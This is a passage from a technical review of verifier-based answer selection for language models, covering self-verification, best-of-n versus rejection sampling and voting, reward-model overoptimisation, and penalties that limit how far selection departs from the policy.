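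However, the calculation pools the answers to all the problems, which can inflate the gain. Suppose a policy always solves an easy problem and never solves a hard one, and the verifier accepts every answer to the easy problem and half the answers to the hard one. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are correct, compared with half of all answers, so the gain is 17 percentage points. Rejection sampling would still solve only the easy problem. Verifier gain is safer for comparing verifiers than for predicting how much a verifier will improve on the policy.

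Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from a verifier in the same family, such as a larger Llama, and most from a verifier in another family. Self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, the strongest in the study. Models that solved more problems also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by an average of 35.4 points and made them better verifiers for other families, but it reduced their gains from self-checking.

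Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check finds little new. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's. This explanation fits the results, but a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and four model families are a small sample.

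They also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Part of this pattern may arise because the averages compare different sets of mistakes as well as different verifiers. A strong model's own mistakes may be hard for any verifier to spot, whereas many of the mistakes it checks from other families come from weaker policies.

Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about science, social science or common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Matrix multiplication gave small gains too, even though there is a shortcut for checking a matrix product. Lu and colleagues explain the small gains by saying that no such shortcut exists, but to check whether A times B equals C, one can multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare the results. For 10-by-10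 matrices, this takes 300 multiplications instead of 1,000. The models apparently did not benefit from this shortcut, so the existence of an easy check does not mean that a language model will use it.

### A model that chose among its own runs

A report that circulated in August 2026 seems to contradict these findings. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight reasoning model, reportedly raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the command-line benchmark, from 79% to 88% by choosing among five of its own runs. According to Lu and colleagues, a model like this should gain almost nothing from checking itself.

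The figure is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than a published experiment. The baseline is also uncertain. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* puts a refreshed version of V4 Flash at 82.7% on the same benchmark. If the August test used that version, the gain would be about five points rather than nine. Chance alone probably does not explain a nine-point gain, provided that 79% is the average of the same five runs. If the benchmark still has about 89 tasks, nine points is eight tasks. Even if the runs had mixed results on 25 tasks, picking at random would usually land within two or three tasks of the average.

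Selection by a different model has produced smaller gains on similar tasks. In April, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that selecting among five runs from Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 86.4%. Their later test with GPT-5.5 showed a gain of 3.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the runs in both tests. V4 Flash is a much newer model and may simply be a better judge.

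The conflict with Lu and colleagues may come from how the candidates are compared. Their models gave verdicts, but choosing among five runs needs only a ranking. Suppose a model scores its own runs from 1 to 20, giving successful runs 17 or 18 and failures 15 or 16. With a pass mark of 10, it accepts every run, so rejection sampling stops at the first one and gains nothing. If it compares all five scores, it picks a successful run whenever there is one. A general bias towards its own work raises all the scores without changing their order. Comparing runs in pairs could help further by drawing attention to where they differ. Neither kind of comparison helps with a mistake that the model makes in every run.

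The finer scores described earlier may also have helped. Kwok and colleagues asked Qwen 3.6 35B to judge which of two robot videos showed more progress on a task. It ranked 70.8% of the pairs correctly with whole-number grades, and 87.4% with grades weighted by its probabilities and averaged over eight readings. On Terminal-Bench the improvement was only a few points, although one weighted reading was about as accurate as the average of sixteen ordinary readings. Finer scores are therefore unlikely to explain all of the DeepSeek result.

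Long runs give the verifier more evidence than short answers do. An agent's log contains error messages, test results and file contents, which come from the computer and not from the model's training. The model sees only one log during each run, but as the verifier it can read all five. In the database task described earlier, a judge could tell from the logs which run had checked its query properly, even if it could not have written a better query.

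An experiment that applied verdicts, separate scores and pairwise comparisons to the same five runs could distinguish these explanations. Until someone runs it, the DeepSeek figure is a good reason to test self-verification on agents' runs, but it does not reliably predict the size of the gain.

### Choosing an answer or solving the problem again

When a judge picks the right candidate, it may have recognised a good answer, or it may have solved the problem and looked for a match. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), an audit of best-of-n for questions about long videos, separates these possibilities. The policy, Qwen3.5-27B, sees 64 frames of a video and writes eight reasoned answers to a multiple-choice question. A second model sees its own selection of frames and chooses among the candidates. As a control, the same model answers the same question from the same frames with the candidates withheld.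 The difference is the Selection Increment:

Selection Increment = accuracy with the candidates − accuracy without them

The audit also checks whether the judge picks one of the policy's candidates. If the policy has proposed only A and C, the judge may still answer D. The usual scoring gives credit if D is correct, even though D was not a candidate, while a stricter scoring counts any such answer as wrong. These answers made up less than 1% of the choices for some judges and about 13% for one weak judge.

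The main benchmark, Video-Holmes, has 1,837 questions with six options each. A single answer from the policy was right 55.6% of the time, a majority vote over eight answers 58.9%, and the answer chosen by the best verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.0%. Coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of the eight answers was right, was 78.8%. The verifier gained about 3 of the 20 points between the vote and coverage, but this gain was no longer statistically significant under the stricter scoring after a correction for the number of comparisons. With sixteen answers, coverage rose to 82.5% while the vote barely changed, at 59.0%.

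| Verifier | Accuracy without the candidates | Selection Increment | Accuracy with the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (also the policy) | 27.7% | +28.7 | 59.0% |
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5% | +19.3 | 51.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | +17.6 | about 57% |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | +10.9 | about 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | +7.9 | 62.0% |

The columns do not add up exactly for Qwen, probably because each difference covers only the questions with valid answers under both conditions.

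Phi-3.5-V, a small and weak model, scored 19.3 points higher with the candidates than alone, but still finished 7.1 points below the vote and 3.8 points below a random pick among the candidates. Its large increment mostly reflects its low accuracy alone, 32.5%. A random pick would have shown an increment of 23.1 points over that figure. The increments shrink down the table for much the same reason. Accuracy with the candidates varies by only about 10 points, while accuracy without them varies by 26, so the worst solvers have the largest increments.

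Qwen scored 55.6% as the policy and 27.7% as the control, probably because the policy reasoned at length before answering, while the control answered directly and from fewer frames. In that case, the candidates gave the verifier the results of reasoning it had not done itself, but a single answer from the policy provides nearly all of that benefit. As the verifier, Qwen chose correctly 58.95% of the time, compared with 58.90% for the majority vote, so it may have done little more than follow the most common answer.

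Results for another judge, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, varied across three more benchmarks. The middle column below is calculated from the judge's accuracy with the candidates and its Selection Increment.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Muse without the candidates | Muse with the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.2% | about 88.3% | 87.2% |
| MLVU-Test | 73.2% | about 68.3% | 74.0% |
| VRBench | 91.0% | about 84.1% | 87.8% |

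On TempCompass, Muse did slightly better answering directly than selecting from the candidates, so a user with access to Muse has no reason to generate them. Selection still beat the vote by almost eight points, which would normally count as a success for best-of-n. On VRBench, the candidates helped Muse, but the vote was better still and needed no second model. On MLVU-Test, Muse with the candidates did best, but its lead over the vote was small enough to be chance.

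These results also suggest that the gap between coverage and the vote is a poor predictor of what a verifier will add. The gap was about 11 points on TempCompass, where GPT-5.6 Sol beat the vote by 9.4 points, and about 14 on MLVU-Test, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2 points below the vote. A large gap leaves room for improvement, but the verifier has to be able to answer or check the questions that make up the gap.

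The audit also swapped the roles of Qwen and Muse on Video-Holmes. Muse's choices beat the vote by 2.8 points with Qwen's candidates and by 0.8 with its own. Qwen's choices matched the vote in both cases. Muse did better with another family's candidates, as Lu and colleagues would predict, but Qwen did not. A verifier apparently needs to be good at the task as well as different from the policy. Lu and colleagues measured gains over a single answer, which a verifier can improve on without beating a vote.

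### How strong a checker must be to overrule a vote

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, compared two checkers on the same candidate solutions. Small open-weight models wrote four solutions to each problem from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. If all four answers agreed, the system submitted that answer without a check. Otherwise, it showed a checker one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts.

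For each solution, the checker quoted the relevant facts from the problem and assessed whether the solution had used them correctly and whether the conditions for its method held. If only one solution passed, the system submitted that solution's answer. If several passed, it submitted the one with the most votes, and if none passed, it submitted the majority answer. The checker was the model that had written the solutions in one condition and a stronger model in the other.

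| Change from the majority vote, in points | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection (coverage) | +6 | +12 | +18 |
| Stronger model, structured check | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Stronger model, free-form judgement | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Solver checking its own solutions | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

Replacing the solver with a stronger model as the checker turned a loss into a gain on every benchmark. The structured check did not cause the gain, because the same checker did better when it could reason freely and name its choice. With the structured check, the stronger model corrected 148 wrong majority answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. The extra computation was 44% of that used for the four solutions on GSM8K, and equal to it on JEEBench.

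Agrawal and colleagues had set a condition in advance for when a checker should overrule a vote. From development problems, they estimated how often an answer with a given number of votes is correct and converted this to odds, written ρ. The evidence for a rival answer with v_c votes has to outweigh the lead of the majority answer with v_m votes:

Λ > ρ(v_m) / ρ(v_c)

Λ is the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the checker's evidence if the rival is correct divided by the chance of seeing it if the rival is wrong. If the only evidence is that the checker accepted the rival, Λ is the ratio t/f from the discussion of the precision ceiling.

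Suppose an answer with three votes out of four is right 75% of the time and an answer with one vote is right 10% of the time. Their odds of being right are 3 and 1/9, so overruling the majority requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above 27. If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance of the single-vote answer gives a ratio of only 4.5. If it also rejects the majority answer, the ratio is multiplied by 0.8/0.1, or 8. The result is 36, assuming the checker's errors on the two answers are independent, so the checker should overrule the vote. The structured procedure has a similar safeguard, since an answer with fewer votes can win only if the majority's solution fails the check.

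The stronger checker helped and self-checking did not, as the condition predicted. The solvers passed their own solutions about ten times as often as the stronger checker did. Passing everything would have left the vote unchanged, so the losses must come from cases where a solver rejected the majority's solution and passed a rival. When a solver rejected the majority's solution, it was wrong more often than right.

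The stronger checker might have been solving the problems as well as checking them. Half the test consisted of altered versions of the original problems, and the checker had already solved all of these as one of the two models that confirmed their answers. Its gains on the original problems alone were 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points, so the effect does not depend on that overlap. But a model that strong might do as well or better by answering the original problems directly, as Muse did on TempCompass. The control that withholds the candidates would settle the question and would take little compute.

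### Why a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to catch

A verifier may work less well after the developer replaces the policy with a better one. Stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass unit tests, a finding that Iyengar credits to Stroebl and colleagues and reproduces on three programming benchmarks. A weak model's wrong program often fails on ordinary inputs, which any test will reveal, while a strong model's is more likely to fail only on an unusual case that the tests omit.

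This is compatible with the earlier result that passing programs from weaker models are more often wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and a strong model is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the tests accept every correct program, 5% of the weak model's wrong programs, and 20% of the strong model's wrong programs. The strong model's false acceptance rate is four times as high, but it writes so few wrong programs that only about 2% of its passing programs are wrong, compared with about 10% for the weak model.

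For verifiers that return a score, such as reward models, Iyengar traces the rise in false acceptances to the threshold. Suppose a reward model gives a weak policy's wrong answers about 0.5 and its correct answers about 0.7, so that a threshold of 0.6 separates them. If a stronger policy's answers score 0.65 when wrong and 0.85 when correct, the old threshold accepts both. The scores still distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and a threshold of 0.75 would separate them, but the developer has to reset it using outputs from the new policy. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so a developer has to write more of them.

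Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern for language-model judges. They had 15 models, the largest open one with 72 billion parameters, answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning and check one another's answers. When a stronger model wrote the answers, judges rejected far fewer of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its correct ones.

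Zhou and colleagues divided the problems by difficulty and found no consistent link between difficulty and the share of wrong answers that judges rejected. Difficulty mainly affected correct answers, which judges were less likely to accept on hard problems. A strong model's remaining mistakes do tend to fall on harder problems, but the more likely explanation for the result is that these mistakes are harder to spot, such as a single faulty step in an otherwise sound argument.

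A verifier can bring a weaker policy close to a stronger one. Suppose one policy is right 50% of the time and another 70%, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers from both. If it also accepts 10% of the weaker policy's wrong answers and 20% of the stronger policy's, then 90.0% of the weaker policy's accepted answers are correct, compared with 91.3% of the stronger policy's. Selecting from the accepted answers can therefore narrow the gap from 20 points to about 1. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, verification by GPT-4o closed 75.7% of the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, a model three times its size.

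A stronger judge does not always restore the gain. On problems of medium difficulty, judges did better in proportion to how well they could solve the problems themselves. On easy problems, nearly all judges did about equally well, and on hard ones, a judge was useful only above a certain level of ability. With strong policies, and on the easiest and hardest problems, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge added little, because neither improved much on the policy's own answers.

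## Whether more candidates help or mislead a scoring verifier

With an accept-or-reject verifier, extra candidates for a single problem stop helping near the precision ceiling, but they don't lower accuracy. They can lower accuracy when the verifier returns a score and the highest-scoring candidate is selected. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct candidate, but also more likely to contain a rare mistake that the verifier scores above everything else.

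### A rare mistake at the top of the list

Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, and two verifiers grade its answers from 0 to 3. The table shows how each would grade 1,000 typical answers.

| Grade | Verifier A: correct | Verifier A: wrong | Verifier B: correct | Verifier B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 178 | 40 | 168 | 50 |
| 1 | 90 | 150 | 90 | 150 |
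| 0 | 30 | 500 | 30 | 500 |

The verifiers disagree on only 20 answers in 1,000. Given one correct and one wrong answer, each ranks the correct one higher about 86% of the time, counting a tie as half. But verifier A gives its top grade mostly to one kind of mistake, which makes up 1% of the policy's answers. The chance of drawing that mistake at least once rises from 2% with two draws to 72% with 128.

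Iyengar gives the exact chance that the highest-scoring of N candidates is correct:

P_N = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) × c_b

Here R_b is the share of answers graded b or lower, and c_b is the share of answers graded exactly b that are correct. The difference in brackets is the chance that b is the highest grade among the N answers. The selector breaks ties at random.

| N | Verifier A | Verifier B |
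|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 61.7% |
| 8 | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| 32 | 60.8% | 84.4% |
| 128 | 30.5% | 95.1% |
| No limit | 16.7% | 100% |

Accuracy with verifier A peaks at 71% with 11 candidates. At 128 candidates it is about the same as the policy's own accuracy, and with many more it is lower.

As N grows, at least one answer will almost certainly get the top grade, so accuracy approaches the share of top-graded answers that are correct. This share is 2 in 12 for verifier A and 12 in 12 for verifier B. The same holds for continuous scores if the share of correct answers approaches a single value as scores near the top of their range.

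With a threshold, the precision ceiling is an average over all accepted candidates. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate depends on the verifier's reliability at the top of its range, which may be higher or lower than that average. Iyengar's data contain both cases. On SWE-bench Verified, submitting the highest-scoring agent run beat every acceptance threshold when there were at least two runs to choose from. On MATH-500, the answer scored highest by Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On the science questions of GPQA, Weaver's highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than answers accepted by a single judge.

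### What the curve of acceptances determines

Dorner and colleagues show that for right-or-wrong answers, best-of-n accuracy on a problem depends only on p and the verifier's ROC curve. If T(F) is the true acceptance rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate is F, then

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The integral runs from 0 to 1. The function ψ is the chance that a candidate scores below the threshold, so ψ^(N−1) is the chance that all the other candidates do. The quantity subtracted from 1 is therefore the chance that a wrong candidate scores highest.

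With two candidates, the formula reduces to

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC

where AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the verifier ranks a correct candidate above a wrong one. Verifiers A and B have nearly the same area, so they perform almost identically at N = 2. With many candidates, only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is strictest. Two curves can enclose the same area and start very differently, which is why results at small N do not predict results at large N.

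If the curve is concave, meaning that a higher score never makes a candidate less likely to be correct, accuracy can't fall as N grows. It may still level off anywhere short of 100%, and results at small N are not enough to predict where. Overoptimisation on right-or-wrong tasks therefore requires a non-concave curve. Verifier A has one, because 82% of the answers it grades 2 are correct but only 17% of those it grades 3. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy fell beyond about 400 solutions, so their verifier must have had a non-concave curve on at least some problems.

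### When rejection sampling beats best-of-n

Dorner and colleagues also prove that with a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. For example, with a perfect verifier and p = 0.3, rejection sampling takes 3.3 draws on average and always ends with a correct answer, whereas best-of-4 fails 24% of the time. This is because rejection sampling continues until it draws a correct answer, while best-of-4 always uses exactly four draws, even if the first is correct.

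Rejection sampling can also outperform best-of-n without a concave curve. If verifier A accepts every answer graded 2 or 3, rejection sampling needs 4.3 draws on average and is right 78% of the time, an accuracy that best-of-n never reaches with the same verifier. But too strict a threshold can reduce accuracy, as too large an N can. If the verifier accepts only grade 3, accuracy drops to 17% and the average search takes 83 draws.

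With answers from Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K and MATH-500, rejection sampling did better than best-of-n at small budgets, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones, as the theory predicts. Many developers may still prefer best-of-n because it uses a fixed amount of compute and can generate all the candidates in parallel. Rejection sampling also requires choosing a threshold.

### The first measurements of overoptimisation

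Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as selection raises a reward model's score. Using human graders would have required an enormous number of judgements, so they treated the scores of one reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of the policy's answers. They then selected answers with a proxy and graded those answers with the gold model.

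As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they fitted the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the distance between the policy's outputs and the selected ones, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β. For distance they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the selected outputs, where q and p here are an output's probabilities with and without selection. The standard formula for best-of-n is

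distance = log N − (N − 1)/N

The distance is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at a distance of 4, or about 150 candidates. It would return to its starting level only at about 24 million candidates, because each tenfold increase in candidates adds only 2.3 to the distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using results up to N = 1,000, and it also fit later results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 it was hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance as a smaller policy's.

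Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality by itself. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of any increase in the score is, on average, real improvement, so quality rises more slowly than the score but keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give its highest scores to answers far too long to be useful.

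The gold model is itself a model, so its judgements may differ from what people want. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it does not capture any such difference.

### Corrections to the distance

The distance formula follows from BOND's expression for best-of-n probabilities. Selection multiplies an output's probability under the policy by N × q^(N−1), where q is now the output's rank among the policy's outputs, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs gives log N − (N − 1)/N. The calculation assumes that outputs rarely repeat.

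Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the distance. Their example is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many candidates the system draws, it can at most choose the better output every time, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000 and keeps growing as N increases.

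If no output has a probability above δ, the error in the formula is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With 1,000 candidates and δ of one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002. Any particular long written answer usually has a probability far below one in a billion, so the correction probably changes little in Gao and colleagues' curves. The correction matters for policies that choose from a short list.

Beirami and colleagues also show that, by the verifier's scores, the output selected from N candidates beats a fresh output from the policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time. If outputs never tie, the fresh output is as likely as any other to be the best of the N + 1, so it wins 1/(N + 1) of the time. The limit is 90% at N = 9 and 99% at N = 99, and going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises it by less than one percentage point.

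### How the verifier's training data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For a verifier that learns from M comparisons and a selection rule at distance K from the policy, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2rM)})

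where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and r is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term limits any selection rule, even one with perfect scores, and accounts for the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The M term applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and in this simplified model they reveal nothing about any other response. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, so the law needed an experimental test.

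Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, drew up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score over all values of N. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to clearly favour either law. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

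The peak gain therefore grows very slowly with data. Ignoring constants, doubling the peak gain reached with 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000^4, or a trillion, comparisons. The best distance grows with log M, and distance grows with log N, so a verifier trained on more data can use more candidates. Aouad and colleagues' recommendation is, in effect, to increase N roughly in proportion to M, although their proofs leave room for slower growth. A value of N that works for one reward model may be far too large for another trained on less data.

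### Whether best-of-n is the best rule

When the reward model is imperfect, another selection rule might use the same candidates better than picking the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for expected reward, the average true quality of the selected output. It measures the reward model's accuracy by its average squared error, ε², on typical outputs from the policy.

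However, best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as under the policy alone, so the verifier's mean squared error can be up to n times as large on selected outputs. If true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the verifier's root-mean-square error is 0.01 on the policy's outputs, it could be as high as 0.1 on outputs selected from 100 candidates.

Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every selection rule falls short of a better policy by at least

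¼ √(C × ε²)

where C is the average factor by which the better policy raises the probability of the outputs it produces. If the better policy draws evenly from the best 1% of outputs, C is 100 and the shortfall is 0.025. Best-of-n with a well-chosen N matches the best possible guarantee if the better policy never raises any output's probability by more than a fixed factor. If only the average factor is limited, best-of-n can do worse than the best rule. In both cases, too large an N makes it overoptimise.

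Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by changing how they measure both the selected output and the reward model. They measure the output by its win rate, the chance that it is truly better than a fresh output from the policy, and the reward model by how often it misranks a pair of typical outputs. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal when N is well chosen, but it can still overoptimise when N is too large.

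They made the change because people usually provide comparisons rather than numerical grades. Multiplying every score by ten would leave best-of-n's choices unchanged but greatly increase the squared error. The two papers are consistent, and Block is an author of both. On right-or-wrong tasks, where expected reward and win rate are equivalent, both find that best-of-n with a well-chosen N is optimal.

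For essays or conversations, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two selectors. Suppose most of a policy's essays score near 50 out of 100. Nine times out of ten, the first selector returns an essay that scores 60, better than 95% of the policy's essays, but the tenth time it returns one that scores 0. The second always returns an essay that scores 55, better than 80% of the policy's. The first has the higher win rate against the policy, 85.5% to 80%, but the lower average score, 54 to 55. Win rate counts a terrible essay as a single loss, however bad it is. It therefore suits a product whose users compare answers, but is a poor guide where one terrible output does lasting harm.

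Both results in favour of best-of-n depend on tuning N, so a developer has to check true quality at the N they plan to use.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises a selection rule for making any output much more likely than it was under the policy. The penalty grows with the square of the ratio between the two probabilities. The best rule under this penalty ignores outputs that score below a cut-off and weights the others in proportion to how far they score above it. With verifier A and a cut-off of 1, an answer graded 3 gets twice the weight of one graded 2. The selected answer is then correct 75% of the time, and drawing more candidates doesn't reduce this.

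On GSM8K, with several policies, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. But Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n usually did better than InferenceTimePessimism or needed fewer samples. InferenceTimePessimism's penalty mainly protects developers who cannot tune N accurately.

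Sriraman and Block propose a simpler penalty that applies only when selection makes an output more than M times as likely (M is a chosen limit, not a number of comparisons). If the limit is strict, the best rule is to pick at random from the top 1/M of outputs. With verifier A and M = 10, the selected answer is correct 74% of the time. Sriraman and Block prove that, with a suitable penalty, this method achieves the optimal win rate and does not get worse as N grows. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a far lower win rate.

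Someone still has to choose the limit. With M = 100, the rule would pick from the top 1% of answers, which all get verifier A's top grade, and accuracy would fall to 17%. Voting among the few highest-scoring solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues did, is a rougher protection against the same problem.

### Penalising unusual candidates

These penalties treat all outputs with the same score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead adjust each candidate's score according to how unusual it looks to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers from the policy, which requires prompts but no labels. Its predictions are good for familiar kinds of answer and poor for strange ones. The selector then uses

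adjusted score = score − λ × (prediction error)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The name "caution" reverses "curiosity", a technique that rewards a learning agent for finding situations it predicts badly.

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

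| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the fall on GSM8K and also raised the peak. More surprisingly, choosing the most ordinary answer, without any quality score, beat the reward model on all three benchmarks (last row). On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward model made the results worse. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, the best mixture gave 80% of the weight to the penalty. These results reflect the unreliability of this reward model at least as much as the benefit of caution, which might help a stronger verifier much less.

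Replacing the reward model's internal activity with that of a random network gave at most 74.9% at N = 512, so the method depends on what is unusual for the reward model in particular. Caution, like KDPE's selection of typical robot movements, may reject a correct answer because it is rare, which is a serious drawback on problems the policy seldom solves.

### Backtracking when the step verifier is wrong

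Some systems use a verifier to guide the policy as it generates an output, favouring continuations that the verifier rates highly at each step. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small verifier errors can then build up over a long output.

In one example, a policy writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and any string without a *c* is acceptable. A perfect step verifier would rule out *c* and leave *a* and *b* equally likely. If the verifier instead overrates strings ending in *a* by 10%, the system writes *a* 52.4% of the time. This bias is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 it produces about 5,240 *a*'s instead of the expected 5,000, an excess of nearly five standard deviations. Every string is still acceptable, but the outputs are less varied.

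In another example, the verifier's rating arrives one step late, which does affect quality because the rating reflects every letter except the newest. A system that only moves forward gets no help choosing the next letter and does no better than the policy alone. The rating shows whether the previous letter was a mistake, but that is useful only if the system can go back.

At each step, Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, either adds a token or deletes the last one, choosing at random with probabilities that depend on the policy and the verifier. If the verifier overrates an unfinished output, VGB reaches it too often but also leaves it too often, because every continuation looks poor by comparison. In the long run these errors cancel, and finished outputs appear with the right probabilities despite the wrong intermediate ratings. This requires an accurate check on finished outputs, such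 as a program that confirms that all brackets match.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained verifiers on writing sequences of matching brackets and generating test cases for Python code. VGB reproduced the intended distribution of outputs better than simpler sampling methods. In the bracket test, they compared it with best-of-n and rejection sampling applied to blocks of 1 to 16 tokens, with 2 to 32 candidates per block. In a third test, on text under a formal constraint, VGB produced more coherent text than the usual method, which blocks forbidden tokens one at a time. These are narrow tasks with rules a program can check, and they are much less demanding than a long mathematical argument or an agent's run.

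## What agreement and divergence among candidates imply

If ten attempts at a problem give the same answer, supporters of voting take the agreement as evidence that the answer is correct. The agreement also means that a verifier has no other answer to choose, even if the shared one is wrong.

### How the gain depends on spread

Suppose the quality of the candidates for one task follows a normal distribution with standard deviation d, and the verifier's scores are also normal and have correlation r with quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates then improves on a single draw, on average, by

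gain = r × d × M_N

where M_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, prove an equivalent result in a few lines. Measure quality in units of d above the policy's average, and write it as

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise

with score and noise independent and standard normal. The verifier chooses by score alone, so the noise in the selected candidate still averages zero. The highest score averages M_N, so the selected quality averages r × M_N. A perfect verifier has r = 1, which makes r the share of the possible gain that a real verifier achieves, whatever the value of N.

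The table gives the gain for d = 10 points.

| N | M_N | Gain with r = 0.5 | Gain with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.8 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 22.6 |

With four candidates, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 4.1 points. Keeping r at 0.5 and drawing sixteen candidates adds 3.7 points, but it takes four times as much computation to generate them. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on robot verifiers, shows that M_N grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so adding candidates makes up for a weak verifier only slowly. A verifier with r = 0.5 needs about 32 candidates to match a perfect one with four, and nearly 3,000 to match a perfect one with sixteen.

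If d is 0, the gain is 0 for every verifier and every N. A small spread also makes the verifier itself less accurate. *Learn from What We HAVE* treats the score as true quality plus an independent error, and if that error has standard deviation σ, then

r = d / √(d² + σ²)

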